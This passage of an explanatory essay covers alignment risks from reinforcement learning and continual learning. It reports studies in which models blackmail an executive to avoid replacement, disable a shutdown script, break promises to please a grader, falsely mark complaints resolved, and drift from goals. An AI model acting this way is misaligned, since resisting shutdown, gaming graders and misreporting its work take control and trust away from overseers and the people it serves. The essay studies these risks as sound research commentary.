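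He adds that an agent's plans need not follow its reward. The RL agents he has in mind choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, and that estimate can differ from the actual reward. Many people avoid addictive drugs that their brains would find highly rewarding, because they expect to regret taking them. Some take medicine that blocks the pleasure, in effect editing their own reward. Engineers normally deal with such surprises by turning the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work for years and then fail, once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

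This repeats Omohundro's argument about the chess robot and depends on the same assumption, that the agent plans far ahead toward a goal. It also applies best to a system that has never learned from people. Silver wants to build such a system, but Javed accepts pretraining and only wants learning to continue afterwards. An agent built Javed's way would start with human habits, and its later rewards would determine how many it kept. Byrnes predicts that it would gradually lose them. He thinks language models have already begun to behave more ruthlessly to the extent that their abilities come from RL. Researchers can test this by comparing versions of one model from different stages of its training.

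### Trained by rewards, or learning from them in use

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was trained with a great deal of RL, but in use its weights are fixed and it receives no reward, so it doesn't learn as it runs. Fixed weights and continued learning can lead to different problems. Suppose an agent earns reward for resolving customers' complaints, and in 1% of cases it marks a complaint as resolved when it isn't. With fixed weights, it will keep doing this in 1% of similar cases. If it keeps learning, and each reward for a false marking raises the odds of another by a tenth, then after 50 such rewards it will falsely mark complaints as resolved in about 54% of cases.

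A model with fixed weights can still act on what it learned about rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards, where a grader is any process that scores its work. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one do the same things as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

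The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave two copies of a model different false beliefs by training each further on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed this. If the copies then behaved differently, the cause would be these beliefs, and the direction of the difference would show whether the grader's wishes or the leadership's counted for more. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have worked less well, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test.

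They applied this method to checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from a single o3 training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
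|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty evidently depended on what it expected to be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found a similar rise across 14 coding tests, in which the documents covered trivial matters, such as whether the grader preferred double quotation marks. When the documents instead described conflicts between users and developers and involved no grader, the results changed comparatively little during training. So the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

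The result comes from checkpoints other than the o3 that OpenAI released. The strength of the trend varied from test to test, and the promise experiment compared only two points in the run. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than it had before, so they may also have drawn attention to honesty in general. The method also doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But a separate experiment gave a similar result. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for a version trained to cheat on its tests.

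RL might favour this trait because seeking reward helps with every kind of task, while most habits help with only one. *Physics of RL* explores the idea with a simple mathematical model. Suppose training has 1,000 steps, each step raises the odds of whatever earned the reward by 1%, and a useful habit starts out 1,000 times as common as thinking about the grader. With one kind of task, both grow by a factor of about 21,000, so the habit remains 1,000 times as common. With ten kinds of task, each needing its own habit, each habit is rewarded in only 100 steps and grows by a factor of 2.7. Thinking about the grader is rewarded in all 1,000 steps, so it ends up nearly eight times as common as each habit.

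This example changes the variety of training but keeps the total amount the same. *Physics of RL* therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The example assumes that thinking about the grader in one task makes a model more likely to do so in the others. But a broad willingness to follow instructions would also help in every task, so variety should favour that too, and the arithmetic alone does not determine which of the two becomes dominant.

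Some evidence suggests that rewarding good behaviour can improve a model's behaviour broadly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, gave a model realistic scenarios and rewarded it for beneficial traits. It improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training had not covered, and the gains lasted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. But a reward-seeking model would also do well on such tests if it could tell what they were measuring. Experiments like Højmark's on the same models would help distinguish the two explanations.

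### Do models protect themselves?

Reward-seeking is about what a model tries to get from its overseers. An older prediction was that a capable system with almost any goal would also resist being switched off. Since 2025, researchers have tested this prediction on language models by giving them a task and then threatening to switch them off.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents in a simulated world where they used up energy and died when it ran out. The agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack one another, and nobody told them to survive. When food was plentiful, they often shared. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked in more than 80% of cases. The researchers also told agents to fetch treasure. All of them complied when the route was safe, but only 33% did when it led through deadly poison.

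Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models habits that favour survival. The models may instead have recognised a survival game and played it. The treasure result is also ambiguous, because an agent that expects to die on the way is unlikely to bring the treasure back, and so has a reason to avoid the trip even if it doesn't mind dying.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic setting. A model managing a fictional company's email learned from it that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. The study tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The threat of replacement could cause blackmail even when the company's plans did not conflict with the model's assigned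 goal. With neither a threat nor a conflict, blackmail was very rare.

Critics objected that the story left the model little else to do. Anthropic acknowledged that the prompts put the important facts side by side, which may have made blackmail look like the expected next step. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said the scenario was a test. This can be read as reassuring, or as alarming because real cases are the ones that matter. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, hardly ever blackmailed in such scenarios, but it was much more likely to say it suspected a test.

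Palisade Research tested a plainer threat in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). A model working through a series of maths problems was warned that its computer would shut down if it requested the next one. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 disabled the shutdown program. When told to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the program in 7 of 100. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the model had received two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. When they made it clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems, o3 stopped resisting. Palisade later reported that some other models continued to disable the program despite explicit instructions.

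For o3, at least, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation fits better than a wish to survive. But a system that removes an off switch to finish its work is close to what Omohundro described, since his robot also resists being switched off only because it could no longer play chess. In all these experiments, the weights stayed fixed and each run was fairly short, so whatever caused the behaviour, it did not depend on models running continuously or learning in use.

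### Goals that drift over a long run

An agent can also drift from its goal during a long run. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave models a goal at the start, then had them trade shares in a simulation that pushed them toward other objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but all the models drifted to some extent. As the text grew longer, they became more likely to repeat the pattern of their earlier actions.

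In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon and colleagues used the same simulation and found that newer models resist this pressure much better and stay largely steady. They then gave these models a history written by a weaker agent that had already drifted. Many of the models continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Always-on agents could inherit drift this way, because they often work from records made by an earlier session, a cheaper model or another agent. Even a short run can show drift if the model begins with a long enough history.

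A long run can fail without any change of goal. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that failed, often after a small mistake about when a delivery would arrive. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. The failures were not clearly connected to when the context filled up, so a larger context would not necessarily have prevented them. Models have improved a great deal since, but these failures are still instructive because the agents rarely recovered once a false belief had entered the text they kept rereading.

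How much this matters depends on what the agent keeps from one run to the next. Suppose an agent whose weights never change has a one in a thousand chance each day of writing a seriously misleading note. If its memory is wiped every night, it works from such a note on at most one day in a thousand. If nothing is ever deleted, there is a 31% chance that its memory contains at least one by the end of a year. If somebody checks the notes and removes the bad ones within ten days, that chance stays at about 1%.

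### Testing a system that changes after the test

Developers and government institutes test a model before its release, assuming that people will use the same model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* says such a test is valid until the next update, when the testers can repeat it. If the model learns while in use, there is no clear point at which to repeat the test. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, adds that many alignment methods rest on the same assumption. Developers train a model on human feedback and expect it to stay the same afterward.

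This assumption can fail even when a system's weights are fixed. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* distinguishes systems that gather information within one session, systems that also store it externally between sessions, and systems whose weights change. An always-on agent with memory files belongs to the second group. Testers who examine it on its first day see an empty memory, and they cannot easily invent six months of realistic notes. The paper therefore recommends testing how a system develops over time, partly because learning can gradually weaken its safeguards.

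Weights that change while a system runs make alignment harder, because the system's present behaviour does not reveal how it will respond to an update. Suppose two tiny networks each multiply their input by two weights, a and b. One has a = 1 and b = 1, and the other has a = 100 and b = 0.01. Both return any input unchanged, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart. One training step toward an output of 0.9 for an input of 1, with a step size of 0.01, moves the first network's output to 0.998. The same step lowers b in the second network from 0.01 to −0.09, and its output falls to −9.

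Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) show that the same is true of alignment. A language model can pass every test of its answers and then become badly misaligned after one update on harmless data. They built such models deliberately, so their result does not show that ordinary updates often cause misalignment. But it does show that questioning a system before it learns cannot certify that it will stay aligned. They conclude that testers have to examine the weights, the rule for updating them, or the system's behaviour after the update.

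*Foom & Doom 2*, another essay by Byrnes, treats open-ended learning as a source of alignment problems separate from badly designed rewards. That fits Bakman's result, but several of the problems people associate with continual learning can arise under simpler conditions.

| Problem | The least it requires |
|---|---|
| Disabling an off switch to finish a task | A single prompt, with fixed weights |
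| Acting on beliefs about a grader | RL before release, with fixed weights in use |
| Drifting from an assigned goal | A long history in the context, even one that another agent wrote |
| Relying on an old false note | Memory that lasts between runs |
| Cheating more often because cheating was rewarded | Learning from rewards in use, through the weights or possibly through notes |
| Losing a safeguard through a harmless update | Weights that change after the test |

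An agent that runs for months with fixed weights can have any of the first four problems. Its owners can limit the two that build up over time by clearing the context and checking the notes, since they can read a memory file and delete a line from it. Nobody can yet read a change to billions of weights in the same way, so the obvious remedy for a bad update is to restore an earlier copy that passed its tests. That also discards everything the system has learned since. In the kind of agent Sutton and Javed want to build, that learning would be most of what makes it useful.
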